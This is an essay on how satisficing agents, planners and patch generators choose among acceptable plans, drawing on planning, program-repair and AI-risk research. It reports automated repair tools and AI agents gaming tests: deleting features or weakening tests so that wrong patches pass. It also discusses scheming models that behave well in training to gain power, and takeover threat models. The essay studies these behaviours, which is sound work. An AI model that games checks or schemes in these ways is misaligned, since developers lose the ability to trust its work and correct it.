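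In his post, Armstrong proposed a test that separates the two sources of mildness. The test gives an agent hypothetical destructive powers that take no effort to use and checks whether it would use them. An agent that spares the sun only because reaching it is laborious would fail. The test matters more as agents become more capable, because where a plan ranks by effort depends on who carries it out. Launching a satellite is routine for a launch company but a huge undertaking for a householder.

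### Plans that are easy to check

The next argument is an inference from how checking works and has no published source. An agent usually has to estimate a plan's true score, so it stops at the first plan it can confirm is good enough, which may not be the first plan that is good enough.

In the server task with its original target of 10 GB, the agent estimates that clearing the cache would free 11 GB and wiping the volume would free 900 GB. Each estimate can be off by 20% either way, so clearing the cache might free only 8.8 GB, while wiping the volume would free at least 720 GB. A cautious agent that accepts only plans it can confirm will meet the target therefore rejects clearing the cache and wipes the volume, even if it considers the cache first.

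The same thing happens when the threshold is a probability of success. Suppose the threshold is 0.95 and the agent tests each plan in simulation. To keep the chance of accepting a plan whose true success rate is 0.95 or lower to at most 5%, it requires 59 independent successes in a row, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. All three plans in this table are good enough.

| True chance of success | Chance of 59 successes in a row |
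|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.09 |
| 0.99 | 0.55 |
| 0.999 | 0.94 |

Suppose an agent considers ten mild plans, each with a success rate of 0.96, before a forceful plan with a rate of 0.999. It rejects all ten mild plans 39% of the time and carries out the forceful plan 37% of the time overall, even though all ten mild plans were acceptable.

A designer who cares about speed may also move the forceful plan forward. *A Wrinkle on Satisficing Search Problems* defines the best order for a search that needs only one answer as the order with the least total expected work, and Geiger and Barnett, in *Optimal Satisficing Tree Searches*, give an algorithm that finds such orders for tree-shaped problems. This criterion ignores what a plan does to the world. Suppose there are two plans, and plan i takes cᵢ units of work to check and passes with probability pᵢ. Checking plan 1 first takes c₁ + (1 − p₁)c₂ units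 on average, and checking plan 2 first takes c₂ + (1 − p₂)c₁, so starting with plan 1 takes less work exactly when p₁/c₁ > p₂/c₂. If both plans take the same work to check, and the forceful one passes with probability 0.94 and the other with probability 0.09, the most efficient order starts with the forceful one.

The argument applies only when mild plans just meet the threshold and force makes success more certain. Many mild plans succeed almost always, as pressing the button for one paperclip does. A forceful plan with fifty steps that each succeed with probability 0.999 has an overall success rate of only 0.951, and it would pass the test about 5% of the time, less often than the mild plans. The agent could also run a longer test, but it would need roughly 3,700 trials instead of 59 to accept a plan with a success rate of 0.96 nine times in ten while still accepting one with a rate of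 0.95 only 5% of the time. The lean toward forceful plans comes from running few trials, as an agent in a hurry would. This situation has arisen for years in programs that try software repairs until one passes a set of tests.

### A parcel and a flower bed

Planning programs find sequences of actions by searching through a graph of situations, so anyone can follow their tie-breaking step by step. Suppose a robot has to carry a parcel from a shed to a house, and each move counts as 1. From the shed it can step onto the path, into the flower bed or into the lane. The path and the flower bed each lead to the house in one more move, and the goal doesn't include protecting the flowers. The lane leads to the house through a gate, which takes two more moves.

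Breadth-first search keeps a queue of places it has reached but not yet explored. It explores the shed and adds the path, the flower bed and the lane to the queue, in the order the program lists the moves. Next it removes the path from the front of the queue, finds that the house is one move away and stops. If the program had listed the flower bed first, the robot would have walked through the flowers.

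This search tries every one-move route, then every two-move route, then every three-move route, so it works as a satisficer should if effort is measured in moves. If someone blocks the path, the robot crosses the flower bed regardless of the order in which the program lists the moves, because the harmless lane takes three moves and the flower bed takes fewer.

A* (pronounced "A star") is the standard algorithm for finding a cheapest route. For every place it has reached it adds g, the cost so far, to h, an estimate of the remaining cost that never exceeds the true one. It then explores the place with the lowest total, called f. Here the estimate happens to be exact. After exploring the shed, A* has

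- path: g = 1, h = 1, f = 2;
- flower bed: g = 1, h = 1, f = 2;
- lane: g = 1, h = 2, f = 3.

The path and the flower bed tie. A program that breaks ties first-in-first-out (FIFO) explores the place it found first, and one that breaks them last-in-first-out (LIFO) explores the place it found last.

| Method | Program lists the path first | Program lists the flower bed first |
|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | path | flower bed |
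| A* with FIFO | path | flower bed |
| A* with LIFO | flower bed | path |

All of these routes cost 2, so A* has kept its promise in every cell of the table.

### What planning researchers found about ties

The 1968 paper that introduced A* said to break ties arbitrarily, but always in favour of a goal. Since then, as *Solving Flood-It Puzzles* (2026) notes, the standard practice has been to prefer the place with the lower h, which seems nearer to the goal. That rule can't decide between the path and the flower bed, so the programmer needs another. Asai and Fukunaga (2017), in *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search*, found that authors often did not say which further rule they used. One widely cited library used LIFO, apparently because its data structure made LIFO easy to write. The planner Fast Downward used FIFO, most likely to treat the several lists it alternates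 between fairly.

Asai and Fukunaga ran A* on 1,104 problems from the International Planning Competition, with five minutes for each. A* solved 443 with FIFO tie-breaking, 558 with LIFO and about 449 with random tie-breaking. When they preferred low h first and used these rules only for the remaining ties, it solved 558, 565 and about 559 respectively. LIFO does well by itself because it keeps expanding the state it has just reached, which among tied states usually means moving toward lower h.

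These figures count solved problems, and every solution is a cheapest plan. But the tie-breaker can affect how many zero-cost actions a plan includes. Asai and Fukunaga point out that designers often have good reason to give most actions a cost of zero. For example, a delivery company that wants to save fuel would assign a cost to driving trucks but none to loading them. Vast numbers of plans then tie, including plans with needless zero-cost actions.

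Among places that tie in this way, FIFO first explores those reached by the fewest uncounted actions, and LIFO favours those reached by the most. FIFO therefore tends to find a plan with few uncounted actions, while LIFO may return a longer one. If some uncounted actions do harm, FIFO is probably the safer rule, but Asai and Fukunaga measured only speed, and LIFO was often faster. In two sets of problems with many uncounted actions, LIFO sometimes did less than a tenth of FIFO's work.

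They also explain why picking at random among the tied places behaves much like FIFO. If a hundred tied places lie one free step in and one lies two free steps in, a random pick explores the deeper one with probability 1/101. They instead take turns among the depths, so that deep and shallow places get equal attention. This made A* faster on problems with free actions, and it also removes the bias toward plans with few free steps.

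No standard tie-breaking rule is best on every problem. *Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) compares nine common rules and proves that, for every pair, there are problems on which each beats the other by an arbitrarily large margin. In one example, a grid has a corridor that leads to the goal and a dead end beside it. One rule explores 10 squares and another explores 27. Flipping the grid along its diagonal swaps the two counts.

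Fukunaga also found that multiplying h by any number below 1 makes the amount of exploration independent of the tie-breaker, provided h is above zero everywhere except at goals. But the tie-breaker can still decide which plan is chosen. In the parcel example with h halved, the path and the flower bed each have f = 1.5 and the house has f = 2, so A* explores both the path and the flower bed before it stops. It keeps the first route by which it reached the house, since a second route of equal cost doesn't replace it. FIFO therefore still takes the path, and LIFO still takes the flower bed.

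Researchers who compare algorithms have begun to treat an unstated tie-breaking rule as a fault in their own reports. Barley, de Kriek and colleagues (2025), in *A Problem with the Current Methodology for Comparing Search Algorithms*, show that incomplete descriptions of tie-breaking can make results irreproducible and misleading for searches that work from both ends at once. They ask researchers to publish the complete rule or to summarise the results over every possible one. *Evaluation of Baseline Methods for IDD-based SSD External Memory Search* (2026) reports that FIFO and LIFO may solve different problems within the time limit and that neither was consistently faster. Its experiments use FIFO so that all the algorithms share one policy.

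### The order of lines in a file

A planner reads its possible actions from a domain file, which lists each action with its preconditions and effects. The order of the lines has no meaning in the planning language. In *On the Importance of Domain Model Configuration for Automated Planning Engines*, Vallati, Chrpa and colleagues (2020) made 50 random orderings of each domain file and reran 12 planners from a 2014 competition that rewarded finding any valid plan quickly. The planner Probe solved between 67 and 104 of the 260 problems, depending on the orderings, and its score ranged from 37 to 63. It ranked eighth on its typical results, but could have ranked second with favourable orderings or eleventh with unfavourable ones.

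Vallati and colleagues suspect that tie-breaking causes much of this, but they didn't isolate the cause. When several options look equally good, many programs take the first or the last, so the order of the lines determines which one they choose. The study's scores don't record how far the plans themselves differed. The 2023 review *Reformulation Techniques for Automated Planning* describes how researchers have also reordered the problem file, which lists the objects, the starting situation and the goals.

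The order affects some newer planners more than others. Georgievski, Tekin and Aiello (2026), in *The Energy Impact of Domain Model Design in Classical Planning*, reordered each of five domain files in 20 ways and measured the electricity that five planners used. Energy use varied by less than 1% for the three planners built on Fast Downward. Another planner used 153 joules on a set of problems about a robot bartender when the actions were sorted one way by number of effects, and 39.6 joules when they were sorted the opposite way.

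Some planners favour short plans when breaking ties. *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) describes one that accepts any valid plan and guides its search with quick, coarse measures, such as the number of goals still to achieve. These measures leave many ties, which the planner breaks by choosing the situation it can reach in the fewest steps. This tie-break has a big effect on its performance. Because it counts only steps, it would send the parcel through the flower bed whenever someone blocked the path.

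Fast Downward may be steady because, as Vallati and colleagues observe, it sorts the actions alphabetically before it starts, which would cancel most of the shuffling. The position of an action in the file then no longer affects the planner's behaviour, but renaming an action can still change its place in the sorted order.

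## What did searches for the first passing software repair pick?

Planning researchers mostly measured how fast their programs found a plan and seldom compared the plans themselves. Researchers in automatic program repair have examined the repairs that searches accepted and counted how many were any good.

A repair program starts with faulty software and a test suite, a collection of inputs paired with the outputs the software should produce. At least one test fails because of the bug. The repair program tries changes to the code, called patches, and accepts one that passes every test. All the patches that would pass form the acceptable set. The developer wants a correct patch, one that fixes the bug and breaks nothing else, but the tests check only part of that.

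### How GenProg proposes patches

GenProg is a repair program that uses genetic programming, a search method modelled on evolution. It keeps a population of altered versions of the faulty software, scores each one, and makes new versions from those that score best. It copies the software's existing statements to new places or removes them, but never changes anything inside a statement. The developer specifies which source file it works on.

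A version's score is the number of tests it passes. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) points out that this score gives the search little guidance. For most bugs in GenProg's benchmark, only one test fails at the start, so the original software scores one point less than a patch that passes every test, and there is no score in between to indicate progress. The search can then easily become random. A rival program, RSRepair, tries patches at random, and its developers reported that it found patches faster and in fewer trials than GenProg.

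When a search is this close to random, the first passing patch is roughly a random draw from the passing patches the generator proposes, as in the server example.

### Passing the tests by deleting the feature

GenProg's developers had reported fixes for 55 of 105 bugs in large open-source programs. Qi and colleagues reran the reported patches from GenProg, RSRepair and a third repair program, AE, and checked by hand whether each passing patch was correct.

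| Program | Patches examined | Pass every test | Correct | Passing patches that amount to one deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenProg | 414 | 110 | 5 | 104 |
| RSRepair | 120 | 44 | 4 | 37 |
| AE | 54 | 27 | 3 | 22 |

Most of the reported patches fail the tests because the original checks were looser than the developers intended. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 test scripts checked only that the program exited without reporting an error, not the image it produced. For the PHP language, GenProg ran the tests through a script written in PHP, using the patched version of PHP. If a patch broke PHP badly enough to crash the script, GenProg could count the crash as a success.

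Of the 110 GenProg patches that pass, 105 are wrong. The last column counts patches equivalent to removing one statement or block of code, or to inserting a single return or exit command. GenProg's five correct patches are also deletions, because removing code was the right fix in the two cases they cover.

Qi and colleagues explain that often only one test exercises a faulty feature, so deleting the feature makes every test pass. A repair program has only the tests to guide it, but the researchers think such weak tests may be good enough for human developers, who understand the software more broadly and want it to work.

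Some of the deletions did harm that no test measured. One libtiff bug was a faulty check against integer overflow, an arithmetic error that attackers can exploit. The patches removed the check, which reopened an old security hole that could let a remote attacker run their own code. Another patch left the compression program gzip unable to decompress ordinary files. These harms are much smaller than the ones that worry AI safety researchers, and a developer who notices the problem can discard the patch. The counts therefore measure how often a threshold lets through something its designer did not want, a broader category than destructive plans.

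To find out how much of GenProg's success came from deletion, Qi and colleagues built Kali, a repair program that can only remove functionality. It can force a branch to go one way, insert an early return, or remove a statement, and it tries all patches of each kind, in that order, before moving to the next. Kali found passing patches for 27 of the 105 bugs and correct ones for 3, compared with 18 and 2 for GenProg. Kali never had to consider more than 1,700 patches for a bug, while the older programs seem to have searched tens of thousands. Its edits are also among the easiest to make, so an agent that considered patches in order of effort would probably reach them early.

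Better tests did not make GenProg find better patches. Qi and colleagues repaired the faulty checks, added tests that exposed each wrong patch, and reran GenProg on the bugs it had patched wrongly. It produced 13 new patches, all wrong. After they added two more tests to catch those, it produced none. The stricter tests left no acceptable patch that GenProg could find. This is a fairly good way for a satisficer to fail, since it does nothing instead of something harmful, but the bug remains.

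### How many wrong patches pass for each correct one

The counts so far depend on both which patches pass and the order in which the search tries them. Separating these effects requires listing the passing patches instead of stopping at the first. *Automatic Repair of Real Bugs* (2015), a study of Java software, notes that its repair programs stop at the first passing patch, although a correct one might be elsewhere among the patches they could generate.

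Long and Rinard (2016), in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces for Generate and Validate Patch Generation*, let two newer programs, SPR and Prophet, keep searching for up to 12 hours after they had found a passing patch. Both search the same set of patches, which includes new conditions and replaced variables as well as deletions. The benchmark was GenProg's, reduced to 69 bugs by removing 36 supposed bugs that were really deliberate changes to the software's behavior.

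Correct patches were scarce. For 45 of the 69 bugs, none of the search spaces contained one. For 15 of the other 24, each space contained at most one, and the largest number for any bug was four. Wrong patches that passed the tests were typically hundreds of times more common, and sometimes a thousand times. For PHP they were typically only tens of times more common, which Long and Rinard attribute to its 8,471 tests. No other program in the benchmark had more than 773.

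In its standard runs, Prophet found 285 passing patches in 12 hours across the 13 PHP bugs, of which 18, or about one in 16, were correct. Across the 11 other bugs, it found 2,564 passing patches, of which seven, or about one in 366, were correct. Three libtiff bugs account for most of the 2,564, so the second ratio shouldn't be read as the odds for a typical bug.

Better tests may not solve this problem. Long and Rinard note that people widely regard complete test coverage as out of reach for realistic software. Even in PHP, several bugs had 10 to 100 times as many passing patches as correct ones.

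### The same patches in a different order

Prophet differs from SPR only in the order in which it tests patches. SPR follows hand-written rules, beginning with patches that change the condition on a branch. Prophet learned its order from 777 patches that human developers had written for eight open-source projects. In *Automatic Patch Generation by Learning Correct Code*, Long and Rinard describe the score it gives each patch, which is proportional to

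(1 − β)ʳ × exp(φ · θ).

The first factor is larger for more suspicious places in the code. Here r is the place's rank on a list that puts statements higher if failing tests run them often and passing tests seldom do, and β is a constant between 0 and 1. In the second factor, φ is a list of yes-or-no features of the patch and its surroundings, and θ holds a learned weight for each feature. A patch scores higher, for example, if it checks a value that nearby code passes to a function, and lower if it changes a variable that nearby code also changes. When Prophet worked on a program that was also among the eight projects, its training left out that program's patches.

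In one PHP bug, checking whether a string had a character at a given position raised an error if the position was past the end, when it should have returned a result without an error. The correct patch puts a condition around the error message. A wrong patch makes the function return early, which also suppresses the message but leaves the function's result unset. Both pass all 6,957 tests because the test for this bug doesn't check the result. Prophet tries the correct patch first because its model penalises a return placed before later assignments in the same block.

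Long and Rinard also ran the same search with simpler orders. The table covers the 19 bugs whose search space contains a correct patch.

| Order of testing | Bugs for which the first passing patch is correct |
|---|---|
| Random | 7 |
| Most suspicious statement first | 8 |
| SPR's hand-written rules | 11 |
| Prophet's learned model | 15 |

The random result comes from a single run, but it is about what uniform picks would give. For each of the 19 bugs, the chance of picking a correct patch is the correct patches' share of the passing patches that Prophet found in 12 hours, and these shares add up to about seven. Prophet's order doubles that. For one libtiff bug, Prophet found 1,423 passing patches, only one of them correct, and it reached that one first. For one of the PHP bugs, though, it went through 37 wrong passing patches before the correct one.

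How much the order matters depends on what share of the passing patches are correct. For five of the 19 bugs, every passing patch that Prophet found was correct, so the order made no difference. Long and Rinard also imagined a developer who reviews up to ten passing patches per bug and stops at a correct one. For the PHP bugs, the developer would get a correct patch for 11 bugs with Prophet's order and for 10.4 on average with a random order of the same patches. For the other programs, which have weaker tests, the numbers are 5 and 2.1.

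An order learned from human patches can also mislead a search when the correct patch is unlike most of them. One supposed bug in the benchmark was a decision by developers to stop supporting dates with two-digit years. GenProg, AE and Kali all correctly deleted the code that handled them. Prophet had that patch in its search space but ranked it low, because few of the human patches it learned from consisted only of deletions, and it did not find a correct patch within 12 hours.

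### More options, worse picks

Long and Rinard then enlarged the search space in steps, letting the programs alter up to 2,000 statements instead of 200 and use more elaborate conditions and replacement values. With every extension switched on, the number of bugs with a correct patch somewhere in the space rose from 19 to 24. But Prophet's first passing patch was correct for 6 bugs, down from 15, and SPR's was correct for 7, down from 11.

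Prophet's larger search space contained correct patches for 18 bugs that Prophet failed to fix. In 11 of these cases it accepted a wrong patch first, and in the other seven it found no passing patch in 12 hours. A faster machine might reduce the seven timeouts. More computing time would not solve the other 11 cases, because enlarging the space added wrong passing patches along with correct ones, and the search order did not separate the two.

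An agent that can think of more plans may well face the same difficulty, but the repair experiments test only a mild form of it. Every patch in SPR's and Prophet's space starts from a single statement in the program, and GenProg can only rearrange or remove existing statements. None of these programs can propose deleting the test suite, acquiring a second computer or misleading the developer. The acceptable sets included many bad patches but hardly any destructive ones, so the experiments cannot show how common destructive plans would be in a wider space.

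### Patches written by language models

Language models have since replaced hand-built search spaces. The survey *Large Language Models at the Intersection of Software Engineering and Software Security* (2026) notes that they can propose more varied patches than older methods, which also allows more patches that look right but are wrong.

The usual benchmark for software repair has been SWE-bench, a set of 2,294 tasks from 12 Python projects. Each task gives a tool a problem description and the project's code, and the tool has to write a patch. A filtered subset, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks. The tool submits one patch per task before the benchmark runs its tests, so the patch generator mostly determines which of the acceptable patches gets submitted.

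Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined the passing patches of three tools on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark runs only the test files that the developers changed when they fixed the problem. When Wang and colleagues ran all of each project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They then had a language model write tests to distinguish each patch from the human fix, and these showed that 29.6% of the passing patches behaved differently from it.

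A patch that behaves differently is not necessarily wrong. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 such patches by hand and found 22 certainly wrong, 4 correct and 51 uncertain. Most of the uncertain patches were hard to judge because the task description was vague. Assuming that the certain mistakes are spread evenly, they estimate that 11% of all passing patches are wrong. The true figure is higher if many of the uncertain patches are also wrong.

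That is far below GenProg's 105 out of 110, although the bugs, languages and tests differ too much for a fair comparison. The mistakes also differ. In 21 of the 77 patches, the difference arose because the tool changed something the human fix left alone, and in only 4 because it left out a change the human made. GenProg's wrong patches mostly removed code. Models trained on human code may have learned to add code, though the study did not test this explanation.

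The older kind of mistake still occurs. In one of the tasks, a mathematics library wrongly rejected an ordinary point as having imaginary coordinates when a user created it with automatic evaluation switched off. One tool's patch skipped the check in that mode, so the library also accepted points that did have imaginary coordinates. *Better Understanding, Better Fixes?* (2026) describes a patch by Claude, Anthropic's language model, that avoids the one function call known to fail but does not make the copying operation behind it work as intended. That patch passed all the tests the developers had written.

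Later counts of wrong patches that pass the tests are higher. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for half of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, partly by writing plausible wrong patches and adding tests that catch them. The new tests rejected 19.78% of the passing patches from the 30 best agents. The leading agent's score fell from 78.80% to 62.20%, which moved it to fifth place. These numbers are reliable only if the new tests check nothing beyond what the task requires. Some tests in the original SWE-bench were too specific, and OpenAI hired 93 developers to weed out the tasks that had them.

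Four maintainers of three of the projects, scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, reviewed 296 contributions by AI agents for a study by the research organisation METR, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the tests, even after an adjustment for inconsistency in their own decisions. The rejected patches may include working code, since maintainers can reject code for reasons such as poor style. METR also cautions that the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback.

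These rates might be worse on unfamiliar problems. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the benchmark as increasingly contaminated, meaning that models have been trained on material from it. A model that remembers the human fix has a very good tie-breaker for that task, but the memory doesn't help it choose on a new one. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study in which models did worse on problems from outside SWE-bench.

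People who report a problem seldom supply tests, so a repair tool used outside benchmarks may have none. Ahmed, Ganhotra and colleagues (2025) note in *Investigating Test Overfitting on SWE-bench* that several tools therefore generate tests from the problem description, and that some revise the patch and the tests together. A tool that revises both can make a patch pass by weakening the tests instead of improving the patch, so more wrong patches count as acceptable.

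## Do short or simple plans tend to be destructive?

Nearly all of GenProg's passing patches were single deletions, so a tie-breaker that favoured short patches would probably have chosen much the same ones. A bias towards simple plans could do similar damage. One well-known argument that AI will kill everyone starts from plans weighted by their length.

### Weighting plans by length

Theorists make the bias exact by writing every plan as a string of bits (zeros and ones) and giving a plan of L bits the weight 2⁻ᴸ, so that each extra bit halves the weight. The rule comes from coin tosses. If a fair coin decides each bit, the probability that the first L tosses spell out one particular plan is 2⁻ᴸ. (No complete plan may be the beginning of a longer one, or the same tosses would spell both.)

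Suppose two plans meet the threshold in the server task. The plan to wipe the data volume takes 12 bits to write, and the plan to clear the cache takes 15. Their weights are 1/4,096 and 1/32,768, a ratio of eight to one, so an agent that picks in proportion to weight wipes the volume with probability 8/9. An agent that always takes the shortest plan is certain to wipe it.

A plan's length depends on the language it is written in. A language designed for server administrators might have a 5-bit word for clearing the cache and still need 12 bits for wiping the volume. Clearing the cache would then have 128 times the weight of wiping the volume, which would have its chance fall to 1/129.

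Any general-purpose programming language can translate plans from any other, so switching languages lengthens a plan by at most the length of the translating program. But even a 100-bit translator allows a plan's weight to change by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, which is enough to reverse almost any ranking of short plans.

The weight of a kind of plan is the total weight of its members, so details that a plan leaves open don't reduce its weight. For example, if a 15-bit plan leaves ten further bits open, it has 1,024 versions of 25 bits. Each has 1/1,024 of the weight of the 15-bit plan, so together they weigh as much as that plan.

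### Bensinger's random plan

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI, published Rob Bensinger's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* in 2023. Bensinger imagines drawing a plan at random from all writable plans, "weighted by length, in any extant formal language". All anyone knows about the plan is that carrying it out would achieve some superhumanly ambitious technological goal, such as fast whole-brain emulation (a working copy of a human brain that runs quickly on a computer). He claims that pressing a button to carry out the plan would very probably kill all humans.

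Bensinger accepts that some successful plans for fast emulation are safe, but he thinks the vast majority are not, for three reasons. Fast emulation is so hard that achieving it usually requires enough knowledge and technology to do many other dangerous things. A plan is also more likely to succeed if it gathers as many resources as possible and eliminates potential threats, since both help with almost any goal. Finally, human bodies and the food, water, air and sunlight they need are resources, and people are a potential threat because they could build a rival AI.

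The claim is that a large share of the plans that achieve a very hard goal are dangerous, where the size of that share depends on how the plans are weighted. Bensinger's reasons support the idea that achieving hard goals is dangerous, but none of them concerns the length of a plan.

The length weighting is there for a technical reason. Infinitely many plans can be written down, and they can't all have the same positive probability, because the probabilities would add up to more than 1. Any method of drawing a plan at random from all of them must therefore favour some over others, and the standard choice is to favour short ones.

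Favoring shorter plans also makes the steps that worry Bensinger less likely, since gathering resources and eliminating threats take extra text. Suppose a modest plan succeeds with probability p, and an aggressive version with k extra bits always succeeds. The modest plan is 2ᵏ times as likely to be drawn. If we learn that the drawn plan succeeded, the odds of the aggressive version over the modest one rise by a factor of 1/p. The two are then equally likely when k = log₂(1/p).

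| Chance that the modest plan succeeds | Extra bits at which both plans are equally likely |
|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10 |
| 1 in a million | 20 |
| 1 in 10³⁰ | 100 |

An efficient code for English needs roughly one bit per letter, so 20 bits is about four words. The extra bits only have to specify that the plan contains some aggressive step, because the weights of all wordings of that step add up. Even so, if modest plans work half the time, length weighting keeps the aggressive versions rare. They become common only when modest plans almost never work, which may be true of inventing fast brain emulation. So Bensinger's conclusion depends mostly on how hard the goal is.

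A commenter on the post similarly argued, without the arithmetic, that a fully worked-out plan to take over the world might easily be more complex than a plan that does the job without a takeover. The commenter also thought that Bensinger was implicitly assuming an AI that maximises its chance of success. If the AI instead takes the first plan that seems good enough, the danger depends on which plans its biases favour, which is an empirical question.

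The calculation supports this commenter. If a satisficer with a threshold of 0.95 draws from the acceptable plans and gives shorter ones more weight, a modest plan with a success rate of 0.96 gets more weight than any longer version of itself. The aggressive plan's higher success rate helps it only if the modest plan falls below the threshold.

### What a short plan leaves out

Length weighting can also favour harmful plans, because each exception that prevents harm makes a plan longer. For example, "delete every file older than a year" is shorter than "delete every file older than a year except the backups". If the exception takes 10 bits, the plan without it gets 1,024 times as much weight. A plan that omits ten such exceptions gets about 10³⁰ times as much weight as one that includes them all. People have many wishes that a plan could violate, and a short plan can mention few of them.

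For an easy goal, the shortest plan usually does little. Harm that needs its own instructions, as in Armstrong's cream cheese example, makes a plan longer, so length weighting works against it, much as sorting plans by effort does. But an exception that prevents harm also makes a plan longer, so length weighting favours harm that happens because nobody wrote the exception. Whether it favours destructive plans overall depends on which kind of harm is more common among the plans that meet the threshold.

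For a hard goal, the shortest successful plan may be to run a program that works out the rest. In another reply to Bensinger's post, a commenter agreed that random short plans would be dangerous, but mostly because they would amount to "run this sketchy python program on your cluster, then do what it says". Writing out every step of an emulation project might take millions of bits, while a program that searches for the steps might take a few thousand, and the commenter expected that program to produce an extremely capable AI. The argument seemed mostly circular to the commenter, since the plan itself contained the technology that made it dangerous.

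Bensinger answered that this adds a step to the explanation without making it circular. He prefers to say that the danger lies in sequences of actions, because people who think it lies in programs may assume that a program is safe if it controls no machinery. The result is the same if humans carry out the dangerous plan for it.

The commenter thought the space of short programs was a poor guide to how AI will go in practice. This is a strong objection, since no developer builds an AI by drawing short programs at random.

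### From short plans to simple networks

Bensinger bases a conclusion about AI on the claim that current machine learning will produce systems whose plans are more like random plans than like those of "a civilization of human von Neumanns" (after the mathematician John von Neumann). He says in a footnote that neither is a particularly good approximation.

A preference for simple neural networks is different from a preference for short plans, as another commenter on *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* pointed out. A network that proposes plans is simple if it computes its outputs in a simple way, however long those outputs are. A simple network can therefore write a thousand-page plan, and a very complicated one can write "wipe the volume".

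Training still acts as a tie-breaker among agents, because many networks fit the training data equally well and the training process settles on one of them. That network's tendencies then help determine which plan it carries out when several are good enough.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, replied to Bensinger that training is nothing like drawing at random from the networks that do well. The usual training method, stochastic gradient descent, repeatedly adjusts a network's parameters a little in the direction that reduces its errors. Others in the thread disputed how far this differs from a random draw. One cited research in which trained networks had much the same preferences as networks found by choosing parameters at random until the errors were low. Such a draw still favours simple behaviour, because more parameter settings produce it.

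Pope answered that any training process can be described as a random draw with some weighting, so nothing can be predicted from that description alone. Anyone who expects doom from it has to say what the weighting is and how it differs from the one behind human learning. A critic asked why it wasn't enough that the two differ, since a different weighting, chosen arbitrarily, would be unlikely to favour the same plans. Pope replied that people's weightings also differ, yet people aren't all enemies, and that training on human data gives networks somewhat human-like weightings.

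### Can one count the bad networks?

*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) addresses the same dispute over "schemers", AI systems that behave well in training in order to gain power later. In a report, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith had set out the argument that training should be expected to produce a schemer because there are "more" of them. A schemer can have almost any goal, while a system that behaves well for its own sake needs fairly specific ones. Carlsmith himself favoured a looser version, in which the many ways to become a schemer are a reason to take the possibility seriously.

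Belrose and Pope replied with a parody, using a network that learned to add four-digit numbers. There are 100 million possible pairs of numbers and 19,999 possible sums. The network trained on 992 pairs, and about 10^430,096,561 functions answer all of those correctly. The proportion of those functions that also get more than half of the other pairs right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute. If counting functions predicted the result of training, training would practically always produce a network that is useless on new sums, yet real networks learn to add.

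The useless networks do exist. Belrose and Pope describe an experiment by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training data. The resulting networks classified the training examples almost perfectly but did no better than chance on new ones, even though their parameters were similar to those of good networks. Ordinary training in the same setting found a network with 98.5% accuracy on new examples, so its tie-breaker was far from uniform and favored the kind of network the developers wanted.

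Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, objected that the parody should count programs, weighted by length, instead of functions. In the addition example, memorising 992 answers at about 14.3 bits each takes about 14,200 bits, while a program that adds might take 200. The memorisers can give any answers to the remaining 99,999,008 pairs, but this freedom doesn't increase their combined weight, which is only about 2⁻¹⁴²⁰⁰, far less than that of the program that adds. Length weighting therefore predicts that networks will generalise, and the parody works only against a uniform count.

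In the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, one participant pointed out that favouring short programs, as this defence does, makes substantive assumptions about what is likely. Hubinger answered that the weighting follows from treating each bit as equally likely to be 0 or 1. But that doesn't explain why training a neural network should resemble choosing the bits of a program at random. Pope and others saw no reason to expect the reasoning to carry over to neural networks.

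Steven Byrnes argued in reply to Belrose and Pope that length weighting can predict both good generalisation and bad goals. A program needs extra bits to specify the goal of helpfulness, but none to take its goal from whatever random bits are in memory. If the program is clever enough to work out that giving the right answers in training serves nearly any goal, both versions fit the training data equally well. He conceded that deception takes more computation than honesty, which counts against it, though perhaps only very slightly. He also agreed that the counting arguments provide negligible evidence if scheming is not a real option for the system.

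Much therefore depends on whether a network can already scheme when training is settling its goals. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less. They reason partly that networks favour functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour sharply on a subtle cue. Hubinger worries mainly about the training that comes after a model has learned to predict text, when developers reward it for achieving results.

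*Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, traces the dispute to a puzzle about circles. An equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the circle, and someone draws a random line across the circle. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is 1/3 if they pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point on a random radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint at random. "Random" has no meaning here until someone specifies how to draw the line, and the post argues that the same is true of picking an AI's goals at random.

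A commenter replied that friendly goals would be a tiny fraction under almost any method of drawing goals, unless someone built very specific information into it. The post's author answered that only a vanishing fraction of the DNA sequences that could produce an organism at least as intelligent as a mouse produce legs, yet evolution produces legs readily. Gyges uses evolution in the same way in *Counting Arguments and AI*, and adds that developers start from human data and from earlier systems whose properties they can study. The comparison shows that a selection process can reliably find rare things. The 2026 post's author acknowledges that it remains open how hard it is to build one that reliably finds harmless agents.

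### Whether the smallest circuit can deceive

Description length ignores running time, so a two-line program may search through billions of plans before it acts. Some researchers hoped that limiting computation would be safer. A circuit is a fixed arrangement of elementary operations, so its size limits how much it can compute, and the smallest circuit for a job might have no operations left over for scheming.

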